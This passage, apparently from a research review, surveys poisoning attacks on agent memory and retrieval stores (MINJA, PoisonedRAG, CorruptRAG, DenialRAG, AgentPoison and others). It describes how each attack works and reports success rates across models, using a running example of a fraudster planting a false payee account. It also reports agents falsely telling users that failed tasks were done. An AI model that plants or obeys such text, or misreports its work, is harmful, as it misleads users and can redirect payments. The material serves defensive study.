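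This could bias the write rates in either direction. A warning label might make the model more careful than it would be in practice, but text placed directly in the context may be easier to plant. Huang and colleagues presented the same content in three formats, and OpenClaw saved the planted rule in 99.4% of attempts with plain text, 67.2% with PDFs and 54.5% with images. Claude Code showed the same pattern. They attribute this to the fact that an agent usually needs a tool to read a PDF or an image, and text that arrives through a tool is more likely to be marked as untrusted.

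In MPBench, the later question was always about the same subject as the planted entry, so the influence rates apply only to related tasks.

### Planting records through ordinary questions

Dong and colleagues call their attack on shared memory MINJA. It targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieve similar records later as worked examples. Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

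1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false reason for looking up patient B instead.
2. The agent follows this reasoning and saves the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks more questions about patient A, each time giving less of the false reason. The agent retrieves its earlier records and fills in what is missing.
4. Eventually the agent saves an ordinary question together with the false reasoning. When another user asks about patient A, the agent is likely to retrieve this record and copy the mistake.

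They tested this on agents for medical records, online shopping and general knowledge, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In most tests, the attacker asked 15 questions, mixed with 50 honest questions from other users, none of which mentioned the victim. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended false record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning.

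Legitimate records can weaken the attack. On one of the two medical datasets, increasing the number of legitimate questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the other medical dataset and in the shopping test, the success rate stayed above 80%.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent and found a much larger effect. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six honest records, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

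However, they tested only one pair of patients, and the attacker asked two questions instead of 15. Their agent also searched by counting the letters that differ between two questions, not by comparing embeddings. Still, the results suggest that a few legitimate records about the victim may protect better than many unrelated ones. If so, the attack is most dangerous for subjects with few records in memory.

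In another test of a query-only attack, on company knowledge bases, Sharma reports success in 65.3% of 150 trials without a defence.

A store that only one person uses doesn't normally give strangers this opportunity, and Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their study. Team assistants do give colleagues this opportunity. Some build a shared memory from everything people write in a chat channel, so one person's message can affect later answers to everyone else.

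### Memories that store only extracted facts

Many memory systems, such as Mem0, save only short facts that a language model extracts from messages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this extraction makes older attacks much less effective. The model may drop a trigger phrase because it looks like noise, or reword it so it no longer works. It may also store the trigger and the false content as separate entries, so a search for one doesn't return the other. The MINJA attack has a similar problem because its chain of reasoning can get lost or broken up.

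Wang and colleagues designed an attack to survive this process. It puts the trigger and the false content into a single statement in which each depends on the other, so the model tends to store them together. The trigger resembles a name because models usually copy names unchanged. A program also adjusts the trigger until texts containing it have similar embeddings, which makes a later request containing the trigger more likely to retrieve the planted entry.

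The table compares three attacks on a personal assistant whose memory already held 2,000 legitimate entries. It shows the share of test requests in which the assistant followed the planted content.

| Memory system | Chen and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store, text saved unchanged | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
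| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

Extraction removed odd wording but not false statements. When Wang and colleagues planted the false content in plain language with no trigger, the three extracting systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. No test request retrieved it, presumably because the requests were about other subjects. In the Northfield example, a false account number wouldn't need a trigger, because any question about paying Northfield would match it closely.

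They also tried the attack on Hermes, where the same model decides what to save and writes the answers.

| Model running Hermes | Write rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the attack mainly by not saving the planted content. In a different test, where a separate memory system did the saving and Claude only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to safety training, though they didn't test this directly.

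The Hermes test assumes a fairly strong attacker. The false content, a harmful medical recommendation, was entered in the chat as the user's own preference, so the results don't show how these models treat text from a web page or an email. The later questions also had to contain the trigger, so a real attacker would have to get it into the victim's request, for example by hiding it in a page that the victim asks the agent to summarise.

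## Why can a few planted passages change an answer?

Hostile text in the store has no effect until a search returns it. The model reads only the passages returned, often five out of thousands or millions, so an attacker who wants to change one answer needs to influence only those passages. *PoisonedRAG* (2024; USENIX Security 2025) sets out two conditions. The planted text must rank in the top *k* for the attacker's chosen question, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

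### Why the size of the store hardly matters

Suppose the fraudster wants the firm's agent to say that Northfield's account ends in 9034. The table shows what a top-5 search might return for "Which account do I pay the Northfield invoice into?" if the store contains one planted passage or five. Honest passages are those the fraudster didn't plant, and the numbers in brackets are made-up cosine similarities.

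| Rank | One planted text | Five planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted: 9034 (0.98) | Planted: 9034 (0.99) |
| 2 | Honest: 2210 (0.96) | Planted: 9034 (0.98) |
| 3 | Honest: 2210 (0.90) | Planted: 9034 (0.98) |
| 4 | Honest: delivery day (0.80) | Planted: 9034 (0.97) |
| 5 | Honest: late orders (0.74) | Planted: 9034 (0.97) |
| 6 (not returned) | Honest: gate B (0.70) | Honest: 2210 (0.96) |

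The rank of a planted text *p* for a question *q* depends only on how many passages are closer to the question:

rank(*p*) = 1 + (number of stored passages *d* with cos(*q*, *d*) > cos(*q*, *p*))

If the firm adds a million passages about other subjects, none of them will come near the planted text's score of 0.98, so it stays first. Only passages that match the question better can rank above it, and it takes five of them to push it out of the top five. Genuine documents rarely match that well because people don't write them in the form of the questions that others will later ask, but an attacker can word the planted text to resemble the question.

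In experiments, the attack described in *PoisonedRAG* succeeded for 91% to 99% of the chosen questions in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and for 94% to 100% in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

### Five planted texts among millions

Those experiments used three standard question sets, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, each with its own store. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. For each set, the attack targeted 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five texts per question. The search returned the five passages closest to the question. Each planted text had one part that matched the question and another, written by GPT-4, that supported a false answer.

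Across eight language models, 88% to 99% of responses contained the false answer. The models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna, all now several generations old. Knowing the weights of the embedding model gave the attacker little or no advantage.

Versions of the attack that met only one condition did worse. The table gives results for Natural Questions with PaLM 2.

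| Planted text | Share of the top five places | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question, no false answer | 100% | 3% |
| Supports the false answer, no part to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Characters tuned to mislead the model, unlike the question | 0% | 2% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the text supporting the false answer resembled the question closely enough to fill 99% of the places by itself, and the attack always succeeded. An attacker may therefore need no special technique if the false statement naturally uses the same words as the question, as the fraudster's letter about Northfield's account probably does.

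The system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. A user could therefore work with a poisoned store for a long time without noticing.

### The balance among the five

With one planted text, the model in the Northfield example sees one passage for 9034 and two for 2210. With five, it sees nothing about 2210, so it has no reason to doubt the false number unless it knows the right one from its weights. Much of the success of *PoisonedRAG* came from crowding out the honest passages in this way. A further test varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted ones, with these success rates:

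| Question set | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A single planted passage still changed the answer about half the time when retrieved with four genuine ones, but those four didn't necessarily contain the right answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked 50 Natural Questions searches without any attack and found that, for most questions, fewer than three of the five passages supported the right answer.

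One clear, accurate passage can defeat the attack. In an example from the appendix of *PoisonedRAG*, planted text credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, but an accurate passage credited it to William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered correctly.

### Attacks with a single text

Planting five texts per question takes more effort than planting one and is easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed CorruptRAG, which needs only one per question. The planted text presents the right answer as outdated and the false answer as the latest information. This exploits models' tendency to accept apparent updates, which also leads them to follow outdated documents labelled as current.

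CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions on the same three question sets, with four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, succeeded for 52% to 83%. Raising *k* from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate. The attacker has to know the right answer, which is easy for public facts and often possible for private ones. For instance, Northfield's real account number may appear on an old invoice.

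*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack on questions that involve several linked facts. A single planted text has to match a more complicated question and still convince the model, so AuthChain supports the false answer with invented statements from experts or institutions. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) later tested AuthChain on HotpotQA with eight models. The attack succeeded for 86% of questions with the small model Mistral-7B and 47% with GPT-5.5.

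Other attacks use a program to adjust the planted text token by token. Earlier versions worked on its rank and its effect on the answer separately, and improving one could harm the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, combined them in one quantity for the program to minimise:

*L* = α *L*_rank + (1 − α) *L*_answer

*L*_rank falls as the text gets closer to the question. *L*_answer falls as the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, and it counts only while the text is in the top *k*. The program lowers the weight α as the planted text moves further ahead of the best genuine passage, so it focuses on producing the false answer once the text's high rank is secure.

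Success rates were 5% higher on average than those of earlier methods, and up to 25% higher. The attacker needs the weights of both the embedding model and the language model. Anyone can download these for open models, which are also the ones people run on their own devices. Texts tuned on one language model also succeeded on another up to 57% of the time.

### When the store contains more honest text

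*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) shares five authors with CorruptRAG but is a much broader test. It compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets, mostly with GPT-4o mini. Seven of the attacks were meant to produce a chosen false answer, and the other six were meant to make the system refuse to answer.

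They also made two expanded versions of each question set, adding 5 or 30 correct passages to the store for every target question. The attack succeeded much less often in both. The table shows results for Natural Questions and the average number of planted passages among the five retrieved, calculated from the study's retrieval scores.

| Attack | Success: standard | Success: 5 added | Success: 30 added | Planted in top five: standard | Planted in top five: 5 added | Planted in top five: 30 added |
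|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 14% | 0% | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CorruptRAG, natural prose | 88% | 50% | 20% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| AgentPoison, adapted | 99% | 5% | 3% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The benchmark's retrieval scores are possible only if it planted five texts per question for every attack in the table, so its CorruptRAG results don't measure the effect of a single planted text.

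The extra passages helped by taking places from the planted texts and by stating the right answer when they were retrieved. The second effect was probably large. With five added passages, PoisonedRAG's planted texts still took nearly half of the top five places, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. In the original experiments, two planted passages out of five had succeeded 76% of the time. The language models were different, but in the standard version most questions retrieved only one passage that supported the right answer. The number of honest passages containing the answer therefore seems to matter more than the total number of honest passages retrieved.

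However, GPT-4o mini wrote the added passages to support the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues began each one with the target question, as the attacker does. Ordinary manuals and emails would rank lower and displace fewer planted texts, so the benchmark probably shows close to the best protection that legitimate text can give. In the original CorruptRAG experiments, adding correct passages reduced the success rate of the attack's natural-prose version only from 95% to 81%. Even in the benchmark's largest expansion, that version succeeded for 44% of MS MARCO questions.

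PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on the standard version here, well below the 97% first reported, partly because GPT-4o mini also wrote the planted texts and often failed to make them convincing. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rate rose to between 81% and 84%, depending on which model answered. Published success rates therefore depend on the model that writes the planted texts as well as the model that answers.

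AgentPoison, the trigger-phrase attack from 2024, originally targeted agents that retrieve records of past tasks as examples. The attacker tunes the phrase so that a request containing it retrieves the planted records, whatever else the request says. In the original attack, those records could lead the agent to call a particular tool. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to make a question-answering system refuse to answer, so the figures in the table don't measure harmful actions. They also tested attacks on agents and found that both AgentPoison and attacks designed for question answering worked well, because these agents also choose their examples by similarity.

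### Newer models and small models

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five single-text attacks on eight models, including some from 2026. In their own attack, DenialRAG, the planted text names the right answer and explains why it is supposedly a common mistake. One such text says that a season of *Chicago Fire* had 24 episodes, and that earlier lists gave 23 because they counted a two-part finale once. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions. "Direct injection" is a simpler attack in which the text tells the model what to answer.

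| Model | CorruptRAG | Direct injection | DenialRAG | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG, one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 50% | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 84% | 88% | 83% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 41% | 55% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 92% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 54% | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 34% | 60% | 48% | 49% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. Every attack in the table worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted most of the attacks better than GPT-5.2, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on 76% of questions here and 91% on HotpotQA. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can use its own knowledge to reject a false claim, but is less able to reject a claim that the facts have changed.

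These figures may overstate how often the newer models were misled. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained the false answer anywhere, so "One source says 24, but there were 23" would count. *PoisonedRAG* used the same measure, and its manual check gave similar results (for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, 92% by hand and 97% by the automatic measure). But that check covered older models told to keep their answers short. The text planted by DenialRAG and CorruptRAG also mentions both the correct and the false answer, so a careful reply is more likely to mention both.

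The DenialRAG attack succeeded on 80% to 94% of questions across the three question sets with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small enough to run on many laptops. Retrieving more passages offered little protection. With one planted text among 20 passages, the attack succeeded on 93% of Natural Questions items for Mistral and 83% for Llama. The planted text's position in the context also made little difference. The study didn't test the still smaller models that phones usually need.

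A larger model isn't necessarily safer. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested 11 models with a single planted text containing an instruction to give a fixed reply, such as "Yes", to any question. Larger models were no more resistant, and Vicuna-13B was in some cases more vulnerable than Vicuna-7B. Models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to attack. Without the part that made searches return the text, the attack never succeeded.

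A model's training may affect its resistance to planted passages more than its size does. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet markedly more resistant than the others, especially to attacks meant to produce a particular false answer.

### How realistic are the attacks?

An attacker often needs only a rough idea of the question, although most of these attacks assume knowledge of its exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions in *PoisonedRAG*, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

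Longer conversations are harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that rewrites each question using the conversation so far, and the attacks worked less well because the rewritten question matched the planted text less closely. But many questions to a personal agent are still predictable, and any supplier can guess that someone will ask where to send a payment.

The tests also mostly use the simplest kind of retrieval, in which one embedding search passes its top results straight to the model. *Architecture Matters* (2026) points out that the original CorruptRAG experiments used only this arrangement. Zhang and colleagues also benchmarked six more elaborate ones, and the planted texts still worked in many of them. An agent that chooses its own search terms and can search several times is harder to attack. In *PoisonedRAG*, the attack on such an agent succeeded for 72% of questions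 on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, well below the rates for a single search.

Adding a keyword search probably wouldn't help, because a text that repeats the question also contains its keywords and would rank near the top in both the keyword and vector searches. Some systems avoid poisoned text by searching only when the model is unsure of its answer. Zhang and colleagues found one of these, FLARE, strongly resistant to poisoning. But a model that has never seen the firm's files has to search for Northfield's account number every time.

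The attacks may be more dangerous for a personal store than these tests suggest. The test questions have public answers, so a model's own knowledge can help it reject a false passage, but that knowledge doesn't cover private facts. A personal store may also contain only one or two notes on a given fact, which makes it more like the standard question sets than the expanded ones. If the firm's store has a single accurate sentence about Northfield's account, only that sentence can contradict the fraudster's letter.

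## How often does a stored error become an action?

A stored error leads to a wrong action only if the agent writes it to the store, a later search retrieves it and the model then follows it. The chance that all this happens is a product:

P(action) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(followed, if retrieved)

If each of three steps has a 50% chance, only one attempt in eight ends in the action, so a high rate for one step is a poor guide to the rate for the whole chain. In MPBench, the product of the step rates was about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes, but each case had only one later session, while a real store stays in use for many tasks.

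### One planted text and five memory systems

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark by researchers at Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tracks a planted text through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task runs in a new session, so only the memory system carries anything over between tasks. Before each task, the program searches memory with the user's request and adds the results to the context. Afterwards, the memory system saves information from the session.

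The attacker's only step is to add text to the result of a single tool call, normally in the first task. The text is an instruction to take a fixed action, such as sending a certain email, recommending a certain hotel or transferring $10 to a certain account. In the main tests, both the agent and the memory systems used GPT-5.6-Luna. The table shows the results for the 93 sequences that stay within one subject area.

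| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Followed when retrieved | Later-action rate | Sequences with at least one planted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

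With A-MEM, searches returned the planted text in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent followed it in 23.4% of those. The later-action rate is therefore about 21.0% (0.898 × 0.234). The calculation leaves out the write rate because the retrieval rate is already measured over all sequences, including those in which the system saved nothing from the attacker.

Graphiti and Mem0 had almost the same later-action rate for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always stored the planted text, but its searches rarely returned it. Graphiti saves the full record of a session and also extracts relations between people and things. A search returns up to ten of these relations instead of the record. In one banking run, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the relations the search returned did not include it.

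Mem0 lost the text earlier, when a model reduced each session to short facts. In 39% of sequences, none of the planted content survived this step. When some survived, searches usually found it, because Mem0 returns up to 20 facts and the stores were small. The agent also followed the text less often with Mem0 than with the other systems, perhaps because extraction had turned a command into a weaker statement.

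Letta adds a block of core memory to the context for every task, much as OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md. It carried out the planted actions in only 16.7% of sequences but in 15.3% of all later tasks, so once the agent began following the stored text, it apparently followed it in nearly every task.

The retrieval rates are high partly because these stores held so few notes. A-MEM saves one note per session and returns up to five per search. Given the lengths of the sequences, it had at most five notes in 413 of the 709 later tasks, so a search could return all of them.

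### Text written for a particular memory system

An attacker who knows which memory system the agent uses can do much better. In a second test, another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, received a description of the memory system and rewrote the planted text over several rounds. It tried each version on practice tasks that used different tools from the benchmark, and got feedback on whether the text was lost in storage, in the search or in the agent's response.

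The rewritten text raised the later-action rate to 44.0% with A-MEM and 46.3% with Letta. Searches returned the text only slightly more often, so most of the gain came from the agent following it more often after a search returned it. The agent did so in 47.1% of those tasks with A-MEM and 64.1% with Letta, up from about 23%. With Graphiti, the later-action rate rose only to 9.3% because searches still seldom returned the text.

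With Graphiti, the rewritten text was also less conspicuous at first. The agent obeyed it in the session where it appeared in only 4.3% of sequences, compared with 23.1% for the original text. But the share of sequences with a planted action in at least one later task rose from 24.7% to 30.1%. A test that covers only the first session would miss most of this harm.

The planted content also spread to new entries. When the agent follows a retrieved instruction, the memory system may save a record of what the agent said and did in that session. *MemoryDojo* leaves the retrieved text out of these records, so the agent's words and tool calls must have carried the content over. For A-MEM, 40% of retrievals of planted content included such a later entry with the original text, and 63% did with the rewritten text. For Letta, the figures were 23% and 54%. Deleting the original entry may therefore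 not end the attack, and several entries that agree can make the instruction look like an established practice.

The same rewritten text had very different effects on other models. With Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash received the planted text in every later task but acted on it in only 15%. With Memora, GPT-5.4 mini acted on it in 49% of later tasks, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna. These tests also changed the model inside the memory system, so the differences don't come only from how readily each model follows the planted text.

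### Rare per task, common per sequence

Real assistants handle mixed work and have longer histories. Another 31 sequences, with up to 60 tasks each, mix all four subject areas. A final 31 repeat these sequences after the memory system has taken in about 48 earlier conversations, roughly 500 messages, on everyday subjects such as choosing documentaries. The table gives later-action rates for GPT-5.6-Luna, apparently all with the rewritten text. The last column again counts sequences with at least one planted action.

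| Memory system | One area | One area, planted halfway | Mixed areas | Mixed areas, with history | Sequences affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Much of the drop in mixed sequences comes from tasks unrelated to the planted text. In the area the attacker targeted, the agent still acted on the text in 11% to 38% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, compared with at most 6.4% in other areas.

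The effect also faded with time. In the mixed sequences without a history, the later-action rate was higher in the first ten tasks after the planting than beyond the thirtieth, except with Letta, where it stayed at about 15%, probably because text in Letta's core memory doesn't have to outrank other text in a search.

The earlier conversations mainly reduced retrieval. Four of the five systems still stored the planted text over 95% of the time, but A-MEM's retrieval rate fell from 70% to 38% and Memora's from 74% to 44%. Once a search returned the text, the agent followed it about as often as before with both systems. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the agent never followed the text. Letta may no longer have moved the text into its core block because its memory was already full of other material.

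Each mixed sequence ran once for each of four planted actions, making 124 runs per memory system. With Memora and a history, the agent carried out the planted action in about 138 of 2,596 later tasks (5.3%), spread over 56 of the 124 runs (45%). The per-task rate is the better guide to whether the next request will go wrong. The per-run rate also matters because a single transfer to the wrong account may be all an attacker needs, and it is the better guide to whether a store containing hostile text will eventually lead to harm.

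The risk per sequence also grows with the number of tasks. If each later task independently had a 5.3% chance of producing a planted action, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks would be 1 − 0.947ⁿ, which is 42% for ten tasks and about two thirds for 20. For the sequence lengths in the benchmark, this formula predicts that 59% of runs would be affected. The actual share was lower because the planted actions clustered in certain runs.

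### When the request matches the planted text

Torres and colleagues reported a much higher rate, with planted emails changing what the agent did in about 60% of tests. Their attacker targeted a particular later request, such as sending a message to a client, and the test used that request. The attacker also rewrote each email until its embedding was close to those of typical messages on the same subject. This worked even though the attacker's embedding model differed from the agent's. With GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searches returned the planted content in about 94% of tests.

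Adapting the planted text to later requests made a large difference. When Torres and colleagues planted a standard prompt injection instead, the agents saved it about as often, but it changed at most 16.7% of later actions, mostly because searches didn't return it. The kind of action also mattered. Politely worded emails seldom got an agent to exceed its permissions, for example by sending messages without the user's review, because the agent tended to treat them as optional advice.

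In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) compared related and unrelated requests directly. They hid false memories about the user in documents, such as a claim that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. Some models rarely save such text, so the researchers also put the false memories in the store themselves to measure the later steps fairly. The agent then worked in a simulated OpenClaw environment. The table gives the ranges across six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for memories meant to cause an action.

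| Step | Related later task | Unrelated later task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Followed when retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Whole chain, including writing | 3–66% | 0–5% |

A separate language model chose which memories to return, so the retrieval figures don't describe an ordinary vector search. But they are consistent with *MemoryDojo*, where planted text affected tasks in its own subject area far more than other tasks. Once retrieved, the false memories also had more effect than the planted text in *MemoryDojo*, probably because they looked like ordinary preferences relevant to the task. An instruction to send an unexplained email is easier to recognise as out of place.

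Claude Sonnet 4.6 presumably accounts for the low end of the range for the whole chain. When it managed its own memory, it saved only 6.5% of the false memories meant to cause an action, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. But once such a memory was in its context, it followed the memory in 60% of related tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern in the MemPoison tests.

Conversation-only tests can also underestimate the risk. GPT-5.4 followed a retrieved false memory in 42% of related conversations but 83% of related agent tasks. However, the false memories in the two tests served different purposes, and Claude followed them slightly less often in agent tasks than in conversations.

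### How honest memories dilute an attack

The honest records that protected the medical agent tested by Sunil and colleagues gave less protection when the agent retrieved more records at a time. The table shows the attack's success rate with the same six honest records and four attack questions instead of two:

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
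| 10 | 38% | 27% |

With about ten records in the store, a search for ten returns nearly all of them, so planted records can be returned even when they match the query poorly. Raising *k* to avoid missing useful text can therefore bring hostile text back into the context. Because this agent didn't search by embeddings, the exact rates may not apply to a vector database.

The studies found that legitimate memories can weaken an attack even when the planted text stays in the store. In *MemoryDojo*, unrelated conversations were enough to weaken it, probably because the planted text was a poor match for many of the later tasks. The assistants that Torres and colleagues tested also had legitimate memories, but these gave little protection because the planted emails closely matched the later requests.

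### Agents that copy their own mistakes

Errors can spread through memory without an attacker. Some agents save each finished task and retrieve similar ones later as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the old output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but a wrong one can multiply:

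1. A search returns a past task with a wrong result.
2. The agent copies the mistake into its new result.
3. The program saves the new result too.
4. The next similar task now has two wrong examples to retrieve.

The three agents tested mostly ran on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 saved examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows their success rates under four rules for saving results.

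| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the health-records and driving tasks, the agent performed worse when it saved everything than when it saved nothing new. To test whether wrong examples were the cause, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's saved paths with correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct paths. The gap widened over time when the agent had saved everything or had relied on a language model to approve what it saved, which suggests that errors were accumulating.

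Removing bad examples later can help, but the program needs a reliable way to recognise them. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the right answers, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the same method lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. An agent at work rarely has the right answers, although a coding agent can sometimes run tests. Newer models probably make fewer initial mistakes, but the copying also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

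### Outdated notes about tools

There is less evidence on how outdated text affects tool calls than on how planted text does. Most of the evidence on outdated text concerns an agent's notes about its tools, or instruction files that the program loads whole, rather than documents in a vector database.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when a tool changes without warning. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar expected a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". The calendar accepted a request with the wrong field but ignored that field, so it stored a meeting without participants. Six models completed a task on one version, then a similar task on the same version or the other one.

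In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning. For example, it listed priority as running from 1 to 4 without indicating which end is highest. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, partly by guessing. Experience with the current version raised the success rate to 100%, and experience with the other version lowered it to 23%.

Full documentation didn't solve the problem, because agents with experience rarely looked at it. They searched it before their first change in at most 6% of runs. Their success rate with outdated experience ranged from 26% to 49%, depending on the kind of change. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

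In these tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested other kinds of memory, using final tasks that required information from the earlier task, such as who was on the user's review panel. Without any memory, agents succeeded at 3% to 10% of these final tasks.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Success, current experience | Success, outdated experience | First change used the old form |
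|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Memory file, loaded whole | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| Three retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| Saved script with a note | 91% | 61% | 71% |

Outdated retrieved notes, the form of memory closest to a searchable store, cut success by 20 percentage points. They were still far better than no memory because they contained the names the agent needed, even when they described the tool wrongly. The loss was smaller than when the earlier task was in the conversation, which may be because agents with retrieved notes checked the documentation more often (in 34% of runs, compared with 2%). Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

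Repeated success made agents more likely to fail after a change. Success after the change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. With one earlier task, a notice that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the user's request, raised it to 99%, but the instruction barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer.

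The most dependable remedy was to read back what the service had stored and correct it if necessary. Telling agents to do this raised success from 46% to 91% with full documentation and from 23% to 69% without full documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as a task with current experience. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change without being told to and almost always recovered.

These services were artificial, and a real one might reject an outdated request with an error message. But Xu and colleagues cite a test of five production endpoints in which four ignored an unknown field without returning an error, so silent failures are plausible.

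### Outdated instructions and code

An outdated instruction does less damage when the agent can see it fail. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects. In 732 runs, two models fixed bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder the developers had since moved. Agents used this command in 78 of 80 runs. They followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs, and never used an outdated code location that their tasks didn't require.

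The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, because they soon saw from the missing folder that the instruction was wrong. With the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line, an increase of a third. But in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, and often the command still appeared to succeed. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the error would recur in the next session.

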